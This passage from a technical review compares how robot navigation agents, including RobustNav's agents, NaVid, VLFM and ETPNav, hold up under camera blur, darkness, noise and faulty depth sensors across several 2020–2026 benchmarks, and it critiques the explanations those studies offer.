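Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran the seven visual corruptions on the agents' image encoder, ResNet-18, in its original job of classifying ImageNet photographs. It classified 69.8% of clean photographs correctly. The next table gives retention for the classifier and the two colour-only agents:

| Corruption | ImageNet classification | PointNav RGB | ObjectNav RGB |
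|---|---|---|---|
| Camera crack | 83% | 83% | 23% |
| Narrower view | 65% | 43% | 31% |
| Low lighting | 51% | 95% | 35% |
| Spatter | 28% | 34% | 22% |
| Motion blur | 14% | 97% | 34% |
| Defocus blur | 13% | 77% | 16% |
| Speckle noise | 11% | 68% | 29% |

Motion blur removes about 86% of the classifier's accuracy but only 3% of the PointNav agent's success. Defocus blur removes 87% of the classifier's accuracy and 23% of the agent's success. By contrast, the narrower field of view is the second mildest corruption for the classifier but the second worst for PointNav.

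Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation is 0.04 between the classifier and the PointNav agent, and 0.21 between the classifier and the ObjectNav agent. These values are rough because there are only seven corruptions, but an engineer who used the classifier's scores to decide which camera faults to fix first would have done little better than picking at random.

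The order in each column is more informative than the size of the numbers. PointNav retention has a higher floor because an agent with a perfect position sensor can reach some nearby goals with very poor vision, while a classifier that guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is right 0.1% of the time. The narrower-view test also differs slightly between the columns. Photographs have no adjustable camera, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues cropped them to the centre instead.

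ImageNet photographs look nothing like RoboTHOR's apartments, which could also make the comparison unfair, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, an object detector trained on images of AI2-THOR, RoboTHOR's parent simulator. They scored it on the 12 ObjectNav target categories by average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and outlines objects without reporting ones that aren't there. Its score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 under spatter and to 6.6 in low light. Low light was therefore slightly worse than spatter for the detector, whereas the PointNav agent lost 65 percentage points under spatter and 4 in low light.

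ObjectNav results are closer to the detector's, with success rates of 6.8% under spatter and 10.8% in low light. An ObjectNav agent has to recognise objects, while a PointNav agent mainly has to tell floor from obstacle, which may still be possible when an image is too dark or blurred to identify a mug.

### What clean depth rescues

With a clean depth image added, the PointNav agent succeeds in 98.9% of episodes under spatter, compared with 33.6% without depth. The agent with depth stays above 95% in every visual condition except the narrower view. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that it relies much less on its colour image than the colour-only agent does. If so, the result is weak evidence for the benefits of combining two sensors, because an agent that makes little use of colour would succeed even when its colour image is corrupted.

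One of RobustNav's side experiments supports this reading. When the colour images were clean but the depth images had simulated sensor noise, the RGB-D agent's success rate dropped to 85.3%. The colour-only agent reaches 98.8% with the same clean colour images, so the RGB-D agent had evidently not learned to fall back on colour when depth became unreliable.

In ObjectNav, uncorrupted depth input reduces the damage from image corruption but doesn't eliminate it. Under every image corruption except a narrower field of view, the RGB-D agent keeps 52% to 68% of its clean success rate, while the colour-only agent keeps 16% to 35%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think this is probably mainly because depth makes the agent better to begin with. That explanation doesn't fit the results well, because depth adds only 4.6 points in clean conditions, but 14 under spatter or defocus blur and 17 with a cracked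 lens.

The narrower view is the only visual condition in which depth doesn't help the ObjectNav agent, which scores 9.9% with depth and 9.8% without it. This is probably because narrowing the simulated camera's view also narrows the depth image, corrupting both sensors. The PointNav agent with depth also does worst in this condition.

### What the agents do wrong

To find out how the agents fail, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recorded five measures in each episode:

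- **Collisions.** The number of actions that fail because the robot hits a wall or an object.
- **Closest distance.** The smallest distance to the goal at any point in the episode.
- **Final distance.** The distance to the goal when the episode ends.
- **Premature stops.** The share of stop actions that the agent issues when the goal is out of range. In ObjectNav, "in range" also requires the object to be in view.
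- **Missed stops.** Of the steps on which the goal is in range, the share on which the agent does something other than stop.

For the colour-only agents, the averages were:

| Measure | Clean | Defocus blur | Speckle noise | Motion drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PointNav** | | | | |
| Collisions | 2.6 | 14.6 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Closest distance | 0.11 m | 0.97 m | 1.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Final distance | 0.11 m | 1.19 m | 1.63 m | 0.26 m |
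| Premature stops | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Missed stops | 54% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| **ObjectNav** | | | | |
| Collisions | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Closest distance | 0.79 m | 2.00 m | 1.61 m | 0.84 m |
| Final distance | 2.19 m | 3.01 m | 2.93 m | 2.25 m |
| Premature stops | 62% | 79% | 74% | 61% |
| Missed stops | 78% | 94% | 91% | 78% |

The PointNav agent almost never stops in the wrong place, even under corruption, because its position sensor always gives it an accurate reading of the remaining distance. It still fails in 24% of episodes under defocus blur, and in nearly all of those it must have used up its 300 steps without stopping.

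The failed runs also stay far from the goal. Successful runs end within 0.2 m of it, so for the average closest distance across all runs to reach 0.97 m, the failed runs' closest distance must average more than 3 m. The same arithmetic gives a similar distance for speckle noise. So when corrupted images make this agent fail, it gets stuck or lost far from the goal and stays that way until time runs out.

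The missed-stop rate in PointNav is 54%, but this is harmless. An agent that comes within range of the goal, takes one more step and then stops has missed one of its two chances to stop, a rate of 50%. The overall rate barely changes under any corruption.

Collision counts don't correlate closely with failure rates. Speckle noise causes more PointNav failures than defocus blur but fewer collisions. Drift hardly affects the success rate, yet it raises collisions from 2.6 to 11.8 per episode. In the simulator, a collision only wastes a step, so an agent that collides twelve times can still count as a success. A physical robot that did the same would probably be unacceptable to its owner.

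ObjectNav agents can fail to get near the object or fail to stop at the right time. Under defocus blur, the colour-only agent often doesn't get near the object, and its closest distance rises from 0.79 m to 2.00 m. It also stops too early more often, and when the object is in range, it fails to stop 94% of the time.

The RGB-D agent's results separate these problems. Its closest distance is 0.75 m in clean conditions, 0.76 m under defocus blur and 0.72 m under speckle noise, so with clean depth it can still find its way around the apartment and get about as close to the object. Its success rate still falls by almost half because it is worse at recognizing when it has reached the right object. Under defocus blur, premature stops rise from 55% to 74% and missed stops from 73% to 82%.

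### A perfect stopping rule

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then measured how much better the ObjectNav agents would do if a program issued the stop action for them as soon as the target was in range. The gains in success rate, in percentage points, were:

| Agent | Clean | Defocus blur | Speckle noise | Motion drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav RGB | 7.1 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| ObjectNav RGB-D | 6.4 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 7.0 |

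Under defocus blur, the stopping rule would raise the colour-only agent's success rate from 5% to about 19%. But it would also raise the clean success rate to about 38%, so blur would still lower success by about 19 points, compared with 26 without the rule.

Better stopping would solve more of the problem for the RGB-D agent. Speckle noise lowers that agent's score by 17 points when it decides for itself when to stop, and by about 6 points (from 42% to 36%) with the perfect rule. As described, the rule adds stops that the agent would have missed but doesn't cancel premature ones, so some of the remaining 6 points may be stopping errors too. But the rule also gives credit to an agent that passes the target by luck without recognising it, which no real stopping module could match.

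### Longer routes

Distance makes little difference to PointNav in clean conditions, where the colour-only agent succeeds in 99.6% of easy episodes and 97.9% of hard ones. Under spatter it succeeds in 74.9% of easy episodes, 18.7% of medium ones and 10.2% of hard ones. The overall success rate under spatter, 33.6%, averages over these difficulty levels, so a benchmark with longer routes would have produced a much lower figure. Success falls less steeply with distance under milder corruptions. In low light it drops from 99.4% on easy episodes to 85.3% on hard ones, and with a cracked lens from 94.1% to 70.5%.

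Under spatter, most of the fall in success happens between the easy and medium bands. If each metre of the route carried the same risk, success would instead fall by a steady proportion as routes got longer. Easy goals are at most 2.28 m away, and many probably lie in a straight line from the start, so an agent could reach them by following its position sensor. Medium and hard routes are more likely to require going round an obstacle. Clean depth removes the effect almost completely, with 99.0% success on hard episodes under spatter.

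In ObjectNav, success under corruption also drops sharply as episodes get harder. With a cracked lens, the colour-only agent succeeds in 21.7% of easy episodes, 5.4% of medium ones and 1.6% of hard ones. Its success rate on easy episodes stays between 19% and 23% across all seven corrupted conditions for which Chattopadhyay and colleagues break the results down by distance. In these episodes the shortest path is 1.5 m or less, and the agent succeeds if it stops within 1 m of the object with the object in view. Many of them may need only a step or two, so the agent could succeed in those almost regardless of image quality. On hard episodes its success rate falls from 25.8% in clean conditions to below 5% in all seven corrupted ones.

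### Agents with other designs

RobustNav's four agents share one architecture and were trained far less than the best PointNav agents, so their weaknesses might have been specific to them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked this with Occupancy Anticipation, the system that won the 2020 Habitat PointNav challenge. Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed it to build a map, guess the layout of space it can't yet see, and plan a route across the combined map. The test used Gibson, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings.

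With a perfect position sensor and no other noise, the colour-only version succeeded in 88.9% of episodes on clean images, 63.3% in low light and 47.5% under spatter. Its average episode grew from 241 steps on clean images to 728 under spatter. The version with clean depth was barely affected, succeeding in 92.5% of episodes on clean images, 91.9% in low light and 94.8% under spatter. Using a map therefore did not protect the colour-only agent. Spatter reduced its success rate proportionally less than that of RobustNav's end-to-end agent, but low light reduced it by 26 percentage points, compared with 4 for the end-to-end agent.

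A depth sensor prevents nearly all of the harm that image corruption does to PointNav agents, but only under idealised conditions. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, the 2020 and 2021 challenges removed the position sensor and added noise to the robot's movements and sensors. Under these conditions, the RGB-D version of Occupancy Anticipation succeeded in 65.9% of episodes with the challenge's standard image noise. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced that noise with spatter, success fell to 41.6%, even though the agent still had a depth sensor. This test differed from the earlier one in several ways, including the noisy depth, the noisy movement and the missing position sensor, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

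The position sensor alone makes a large difference to success. According to the workshop retrospective, an agent that has it can still reach 99% success under the challenge's noise. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that PointNav agents that had scored 99.6% in ideal conditions succeeded in only 0.3% of episodes without the sensor.

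Their own agent, VO2021, replaces the sensor with visual odometry, which estimates the robot's movement by comparing successive images. After each action, a network takes the images from before and after it and estimates how far the robot moved and turned. The agent then uses this estimate, $\hat{H}_t$, to update the goal's position relative to itself:

$$\hat{v}_{t+1} = \hat{H}_t\,\hat{v}_t$$

Every update starts from the previous estimate, so errors build up over an episode. A corrupted image hides obstacles, and it can now also leave the agent with a wrong estimate of where the goal is.

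Zhao and colleagues took several precautions against noise:

- **Reversed pairs.** If the network sees the same two images in the opposite order, its estimate of the turn should have the same size and the opposite sign. Training penalises $(\hat\theta_{t \to t+1} + \hat\theta_{t+1 \to t})^2$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated turn, and there is a similar penalty for distance.
- **Dropout.** Training randomly switches off units in the network's last two layers. This roughly imitates averaging the answers of many networks, without the cost of running them.
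- **Depth in intervals.** The network receives the raw depth and also a version sorted into equal intervals between 0 and 10 m. With twenty intervals, for example, readings of 3.1 m and 3.4 m would look identical, so small errors often disappear.
- **A view from above.** The network also gets a smoothed floor plan projected from the current depth image. Without smoothing, slight depth noise turns into holes and false obstacles in the plan.

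On the 2020 challenge, this raised success to 71.7%, from 64.5% for the previous best system.

*Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* (Rajič, 2022) compares VO2021 with a higher-ranked entry in the 2021 challenge from the team UCU MLab. On the standard test, AI Habitat (2021) lists success rates of 95% for UCU MLab and 81% for VO2021. Rajič ran both agents in 42 configurations: 17 with visual corruptions, 5 with altered movement noise and 20 with both.

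Both agents got worse overall, but VO2021 held up reasonably well under low light, motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise. UCU MLab had a 14-point lead on the standard test but failed under moderate and severe speckle noise, doing worse than a simple baseline. It steers by depth images alone and uses colour only to estimate its own movement, so the speckle can only have harmed it through that estimate.

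Rajič attributes VO2021's performance to the precautions in its odometry. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Zhao and colleagues showed that each of their techniques helped on the standard noisy benchmark, but nobody has removed the techniques one at a time under Rajič's corruptions.

Even with those precautions, both agents failed when Rajič randomly shifted the image, changed its colours, narrowed the view to 50° or doubled the movement noise. Two of these failures are easy to explain in an agent that relies on odometry. If the picture shifts by a different amount in each frame, the robot appears to have moved when it hasn't. In a 50° view, a 30° turn leaves only 20° of the scene visible in both images, which gives the network little to compare. The narrower view was also one of the two worst visual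 corruptions for RobustNav's colour-only PointNav agent, so at least three quite different systems share this weakness.

Researchers still use the 2021 ObjectNav scores as a baseline. *SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares its agent with a conventional one that averages 8.45% success across the visual corruptions, exactly the mean of RobustNav's seven colour-only scores. The new agent uses a spiking network, whose units accumulate input and fire only when the total passes a threshold. Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that brief disturbances in the image often stay below the threshold and so have little effect on the agent's memory. The spiking agent succeeded in 34.1% of clean episodes and 13.7% of corrupted ones, a retention of 0.40 compared with 0.27 for the baseline. Jiang and colleagues also found substantial losses in all seven of the newer agents they tested, several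 of which use large vision-language models.

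## Corruption tests on agents that use language and vision-language models

The image encoder in RobustNav's agents was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Many newer agents contain a language model or a vision-language model trained on far more varied data, probably including plenty of dark, blurred and badly compressed pictures. This training could help them cope with a faulty camera. In tests from 2026, however, agents with only a colour camera still lost between a quarter and two fifths of their success rate on average. A few agents coped better, but they also had a clean depth sensor to rely on.

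### How NavTrust tests seven agents

Jiang and colleagues released NavTrust in March 2026. They also compared four remedies and ran two agents on a real robot, but most of the work is a set of simulated tests on seven agents. Three of these follow instructions from Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-Across-Room (RxR) in unfamiliar buildings:

- Uni-NaVid and the similar NaVid choose their actions directly from the images of one colour camera.
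- ETPNav takes in colour and depth views from all around, builds a graph of places as it moves, and plans its route across that graph.

The other four search for objects in scanned homes:

- VLFM has a vision-language model rank the unexplored edges of a map built from depth.
- L3MVN also builds a map from depth, and uses a language model's general knowledge of where things are usually found.
- WMNav looks all around and has a vision-language model judge where the target is likely to be.
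- PSL uses colour images alone.

NavTrust uses eight image corruptions. Five cover faults that also appear in RobustNav: motion blur, defocus, spatter and two versions of low light. Both low-light versions darken the image unevenly, as in a room with one lamp, but only one adds the grain that a real sensor produces in poor light. The other three corruptions are lens flare, a black disc in the middle of the image, and frames that go completely black at random.

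NavTrust also includes four depth corruptions. Random noise adds an error to each reading. Missing data leaves gaps like those glass and mirrors cause. Multipath imitates light that bounces off a corner on its way back to the sensor, which makes a surface seem further away than it is. Quantization rounds every distance to a coarse step. NavTrust leaves out movement errors because Jiang and colleagues wanted tests that would work in any simulator.

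Severity runs from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.5 for RxR and the object searches, and 0.6 for R2R. With one setting per dataset, the results can't show whether an agent gets worse gradually or fails suddenly as severity rises, or how many centimetres of depth error it can tolerate.

The main score is retention, averaged separately over image, depth and instruction corruptions. Jiang and colleagues caution that it is uninformative for agents that rarely succeed even without corruption. For example, Uni-NaVid succeeds in 59% of clean RxR episodes with American English instructions but only 12% with Hindi instructions. If a corruption cut the Hindi figure to 8%, retention would be 0.67, slightly better than its average retention in English, even though the agent would fail in 92% of episodes.

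### Image corruption

VLFM kept 94% of its clean success rate on average, more than any other agent. On RxR, Uni-NaVid kept 64% and NaVid 62%.

Defocus, flare and spatter had fairly mild effects, with average losses of 6 to 7 percentage points. The effect of random black frames varied more between agents. The three colour-only agents, NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL, lost 22, 25 and 27 points, while ETPNav lost 15 and L3MVN lost none. With the black disc, NaVid and Uni-NaVid lost about 13 points each and PSL lost 28.

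Darkness with sensor noise did the most harm to colour-only agents, lowering NaVid's score by about 29 points on R2R and PSL's by 31. RobustNav's dimmed images contained no noise, so its low-light scores are probably higher than they would be with a real camera in a dark room. VLFM's success rate changed by no more than a couple of points in low light.

Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's lead mainly to the separation between its map and its vision-language model, BLIP-2, and to BLIP-2's training on varied real-world images and greater sensitivity to a scene's general content than to fine detail. They did not test these two explanations separately. NaVid and Uni-NaVid also contain large pretrained models, so pretraining alone can't explain the lead.

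It may matter more that the image corruptions leave VLFM's depth readings intact. The agent can still map the rooms, avoid the walls and explore one edge of the map after another, even if BLIP-2 ranks the edges badly. It still has to recognise the target at the end, so its processing of colour images must tolerate the corruptions to some degree. Having VLFM pick edges at random would help show how much BLIP-2 contributes. If the agent succeeded nearly as often, that would suggest BLIP-2 contributes little.

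The claim that a panoramic view makes agents more robust has the same problem. WMNav and ETPNav both have panoramic views and rank highly, but both also have depth sensors.

Jiang and colleagues add that agents typically take longer routes when they succeed under image corruption. Their averages don't show this for the three agents above. VLFM and Uni-NaVid retained the same share of their SPL as of their success rate, and NaVid retained slightly more of its SPL (0.64) than of its success rate (0.62). If successful routes had become much less direct, SPL would have fallen proportionally more than success rate. The averages could still hide some detours, because agents with corrupted images probably succeed in the easier episodes.

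### Depth corruption

The ranking looks completely different when the depth sensor is faulty. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash for each result that Jiang and colleagues show only in a chart.

| Agent | What depth is for | Clean | Random noise | Missing data | Multipath | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMNav | Locating what the model picks out in colour images | 55 | 49 | – | 47 | 51 |
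| ETPNav (RxR) | Proposing the next waypoints | 56 | 53 | 37 | 53 | – |
| L3MVN | Building the map | 50 | 2 | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| VLFM | Building the map | 50 | 0 | – | 27 | 49 |

VLFM, the most robust agent under image corruption, failed completely with noisy depth. Both VLFM and L3MVN use depth readings to map obstacles and open floor, then plan on that map. A random depth error can put a piece of wall in the middle of a mapped doorway. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by smoothing their floor plans. Quantization hardly affects either agent, probably because it shifts neighbouring readings together and so keeps the mapped walls unbroken.

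According to Jiang and colleagues, WMNav bases its decisions on colour images and needs depth only to locate objects in space. Noisy depth therefore has little influence on where it decides to go.

ETPNav's result is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues stress that it relies heavily on depth, since it predicts its waypoints from depth alone, yet random noise lowered its score on RxR by only 3 points. Heavy reliance on depth evidently doesn't always make an agent fragile to noise. ETPNav passes the depth image through a trained network instead of copying it onto a map, and the network may average out random errors. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

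ETPNav's result also depends on the test conditions. Its average retention under depth corruption was 0.87 on RxR but 0.62 on R2R, where quantization alone cut its success rate from 65% to 48%. The R2R test used different instructions and routes and a higher severity setting, so it is unclear which difference lowered retention.

Averages can also hide a near-complete failure. L3MVN works normally with quantized depth and almost never with noisy depth, but its average retention across the four depth results is 0.56.

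A robot builder therefore can't choose among these agents by one overall robustness score. VLFM would be the best of them for a robot with a poor camera and a good depth sensor, but the worst for one with a noisy depth sensor.

The ranking of the agents changes again when the instructions are altered. ETPNav did worst, with a retention of 0.48 on RxR, compared with 0.58 for Uni-NaVid and 0.64 for NaVid. Capitalising the important words changed success by no more than 2 points, but rewriting an instruction in a formal or professional style lowered NaVid's success by 22 to 26 points and ETPNav's by 37 to 40. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the cause is ETPNav's smaller language encoder, which learned from a narrow range of phrasing. This is plausible, but they did not test ETPNav with a larger encoder.

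### NaVid under twelve corruptions

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, tested a single colour-only agent on a wider range of image faults. Their main purpose was to introduce FlowDec, a network that repairs each image before the agent receives it. To see how much repair was needed, they ran NaVid without it under 12 corruptions, on 1,839 R2R episodes and 3,669 RxR episodes, both in continuous space:

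| Condition | R2R success (%) | R2R retention | RxR success (%) | RxR retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Changed brightness | 34.5 | 0.83 | 40.5 | 0.89 |
| Defocus blur | 33.1 | 0.80 | 40.6 | 0.89 |
| Pixelation | 29.8 | 0.72 | 39.1 | 0.86 |
| Darkness | 29.8 | 0.72 | 39.4 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 28.0 | 0.68 | 34.2 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | 26.6 | 0.64 | 42.3 | 0.93 |
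| Impulse noise (stray pixels) | 24.6 | 0.59 | 34.6 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4 | 0.52 | 31.3 | 0.69 |
| Snow | 21.3 | 0.51 | 30.4 | 0.67 |
| Shot noise (low-light grain) | 21.0 | 0.51 | 30.1 | 0.66 |
| Reduced contrast | 20.6 | 0.50 | 29.3 | 0.64 |
| Fog | 17.3 | 0.42 | 29.2 | 0.64 |

NaVid's retention, averaged over the 12 corruptions, is 0.62 on R2R and 0.77 on RxR. RxR's instructions are longer and more detailed, which may help the agent when its images are poor. In NavTrust, NaVid's retention on RxR was 0.62, under corruptions that included black frames and a blocked lens. Retention scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent and dataset.

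The ranking of corruptions by harm is more stable. The rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.87, and the five most harmful corruptions are in the same order in both.

Zhang and Chen attribute this order to NaVid's training data, which they say contain many lighting changes and much motion blur, but not weather effects or sensor noise. In their view, the agent has therefore learned to cope only with the first two. This fits the small effect of changed brightness and the large effect of fog. But Zhang and Chen do not report how often each kind of image occurs in the training data, or compare NaVid with a version trained on different data.

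Familiarity can't explain why motion blur affects NaVid differently on RxR and R2R, because NaVid had the same training in both cases. Motion blur is the mildest of the 12 corruptions on RxR, as familiarity would predict, but on R2R it cuts success from 41.4% to 26.6% and is more harmful than pixelation or JPEG compression.

The corruptions may also differ in how much information they remove. Fog and reduced contrast are the two worst on both datasets, and both wash out the image. Perhaps fog impairs NaVid's navigation because it makes the edges of doors and furniture faint, which would be a problem even for an agent that had often encountered fog. Adding foggy images to NaVid's training would help test this. If NaVid then navigated better in fog but no better with noise, familiarity would be a much stronger explanation.

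### Newer agents and their stored images

Motion blur harms some newer agents even more, so their better scores on clean images have evidently not brought better robustness. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, tested StreamVLN and JanusVLN, two colour-only agents that do much better than NaVid on clean images. Motion blur cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, and a swaying camera cut it to 20.1%. JanusVLN's SPL fell from 56.8% to 4.2% under motion blur. Changes in lighting or camera height typically lowered the agents' scores by only about 10%.

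Wang, Fang and colleagues also built their own agent, StereoNav, which lost only 8.2% of its performance under the strongest motion blur, compared with 38.1% for StreamVLN. They credit its two cameras and its training to estimate depth from them. But StereoNav also receives the approximate or exact location of the target, which the software draws into its images as a red dot. This gives it much of the information that a PointNav agent gets from its position sensor, and motion blur hardly affected RobustNav's PointNav agents, so we can't tell from the comparison with StreamVLN how much the second camera helped.

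Many VLN agents also base their decisions on stored images from earlier in the route. A corruption that lasts for the whole episode spoils those images as well as the current one. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, measured the effect of the stored images separately in four agents. They blurred a share of each agent's memory, starting with the oldest images, and left the newer ones sharp. Success rates in percent were:

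| Agent | No images blurred | Oldest 50% | Oldest 70% | Oldest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 30.6 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 32.8 | 14.2 |

With half of their memory blurred, all four agents stayed within 9 points of their clean scores. With more than half blurred, CorrectNav held up much better than the others. Small differences mean little, because the test used only a subset of R2R. DualVLN, for example, scored slightly higher (50.8%) with 40% of its memory blurred than with none blurred.

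A robot that drives out of a dark corridor into a bright room is in a similar position, with poor old images and good new ones. These results suggest that it would perform nearly as well as normal once good images made up half of its memory. A robot with a dirty lens would not recover this way, because its new images are poor too.

Makowski and colleagues also measured how much the blurred memory changed each agent's next action at fixed points along the correct route, but this measure predicted success poorly. CorrectNav's actions changed substantially, yet its success fell the least, while AwareVLN's actions changed less and its success fell far more. An agent can evidently take a different action and still get back on course.

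### Tests on still images

Testing a navigation agent thoroughly takes thousands of simulated episodes. Testing a vision-language model on questions about still images takes much less computation, so it would be convenient if the results predicted how well an agent built on that model would navigate.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 distortions to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. It used 42 of the distortions at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at only one. MMBench questions depend heavily on the picture, and the nine models in the main comparison scored an average of 47 percentage points lower without it. On MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge, they scored only 12 points lower.

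On MMBench, darkening the pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 points. The weakest setting of "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if it were behind frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 adjustable distortions did at full strength. Resampling the picture at a different scale caused the biggest losses, up to 34 points. The ICML conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same pattern.

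Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity, which they define by a setting they chose rather than by human ratings, is a weak predictor of difficulty. It predicts difficulty better within a single distortion than between distortions. On MMBench, increasing the strength of a given distortion usually did more harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where the picture matters less. An engineer therefore can't look at two differently corrupted frames and tell which one will give a model more trouble.

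Glass blur was unusual in doing the most harm at its weakest setting and the least at its strongest. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models are sensitive to glass blur and resampling because their image encoders cut a picture into small patches. These distortions disturb the pattern inside each patch, whereas darkening preserves it. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by comparing encoders of different designs.

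These results are a poor guide to NaVid's. JPEG compression at its strongest setting cost the Qwen and InternVL models less than one point on MMBench, but it cost NaVid 13 points on R2R, about a third of its success. NaVid contains a different model, and Zhang and Chen may have compressed their images more. Accumulating errors could also explain the difference. A typical episode in their tests has about 70 steps, and if compression added an independent 0.55% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the agent would keep

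$$0.9945^{70} \approx 0.68$$

of its clean success rate, which matches NaVid's result. The same error rate would amount to about five questions in the 869 that Saxena and colleagues took from MMBench, and could easily pass for chance.

Questions about robot scenes are closer to what an agent has to do. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 examples with difficulties such as transparent objects, glare, unusual camera angles and clutter. The best of 16 models answered 58.1% correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 46.2%. These overall scores don't show how much the difficulties lowered accuracy, because the questions might have been hard even with clear images.

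In one part of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of a difficulty by adding it to ordinary pictures and asking the same questions about both versions. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for Qwen3-VL. The InternVL3.5 models went from 10.0% to 9.9%, but their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

Wu and colleagues found that the most harmful difficulty depended on the question, though they did not test whether worse-looking images were harder. Clutter and hidden objects did the most harm when a model had to point to something or judge relative positions. For planning questions, several models had more trouble with unusual materials or viewpoints. Low light also affected RobustNav's object detector and PointNav agent to different degrees. A still-image test is therefore more likely to be useful if the model does the same job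 in the test as in the agent. VLFM's model would rank unexplored parts of a home from corrupted images, and NaVid's would choose the next action.

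## Changes in lighting

Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated a dim room by darkening the rendered image, which cut their colour-only ObjectNav agent's success by about two thirds. Dimming a lamp inside the room can produce a quite different image.

With two light sources, the light that reaches the camera from a point $p$ is roughly

$$x(p) = \rho(p)\,[L_1 v_1(p) + L_2 v_2(p)]$$

where $\rho(p)$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the strengths of the sources, and $v_1(p)$ and $v_2(p)$ are the fractions of their light that arrive at $p$ (0 in full shadow). Suppose a patch of open floor gets 80 units of light from a ceiling lamp and 20 from a window, while the floor under a table gets only the 20 from the window. The open floor is then five times as bright as the shadow. A filter that darkens the image to a fifth leaves 20 and 4, so the shadow keeps its edge.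 Switching off the lamp leaves 20 and 20, and the shadow disappears. The open floor is equally bright in both pictures, but only the filtered one contains an edge that an agent might mistake for an obstacle.

Darkening an image with a filter and rendering the scene again with less light give nearly the same result if every light source dims by the same factor. They still differ where the original image was overexposed. A filter turns a white patch of glare grey, whereas rendering the scene again can show the floorboards underneath.

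A real camera's automatic exposure control compensates for a dim room by exposing each frame for longer or amplifying the signal. This restores the average brightness, but amplification makes grain more visible and a long exposure can blur the image. If a robot turns at 30° per second, a 3-millisecond exposure blurs the image by 0.09° and a 30-millisecond exposure by 0.9°, or about 7 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide with a 79° view. The camera also uses one exposure for the whole frame, so it can't brighten a dark corner without overexposing a lit wall.

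In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested robot-arm policies on a uniform brightness shift, on simulated scenes with altered lamps and shadows, and in a real room with a real camera. Tests of navigation agents usually cover only one of these conditions, so their results are hard to compare.

### NaVid in dim buildings

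Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, introduced VLN-PE, a simulator with realistic robot physics and adjustable lights. They sent a simulated humanoid robot along Room-to-Room routes without stairs in three conditions: bright overhead lights, the same lights at 6% of that intensity, and a light on the robot itself. NaVid used colour images alone. The other two agents also had depth: CMA, a small recurrent network, and RDP, which plans several steps of movement at a time. Success rates in percent were:

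| Agent | Buildings | Bright | Dim | Light on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Unfamiliar | 22.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| CMA | Unfamiliar | 18.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| RDP | Unfamiliar | 22.0 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| NaVid | Familiar | 21.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| CMA | Familiar | 21.1 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| RDP | Familiar | 23.9 | 20.5 | 21.1 |

In unfamiliar buildings, NaVid's success rate fell by more than half in dim light, a drop far larger than chance could explain over 1,347 episodes. The share of episodes in which it got near the goal at any point (oracle success) fell from 27.3% to 12.5%, so most of the extra failures came from never getting near the goal. The agents differed less in familiar buildings, where NaVid lost 3.2 points and RDP lost 2.8 when the only light came from the robot.

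Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, which CMA and RDP can still use when colour images get worse. This is plausible, but CMA and RDP were also trained on images rendered in VLN-PE, and NaVid was not. NaVid also succeeded in only 5.8% of episodes in a laboratory scene that VLN-PE rendered with a different technique, perhaps because of rendering noise too faint for people to notice. This sensitivity to unfamiliar rendering might also make NaVid perform badly in dim light. Retraining CMA without depth and testing it under the same lights would show how much depth contributes.

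NaVid seems to cope better when a program merely darkens its images. In Zhang and Chen's test it kept 72% of its Room-to-Room success, compared with 44% in VLN-PE's dim buildings. But several other things differed between the two tests:

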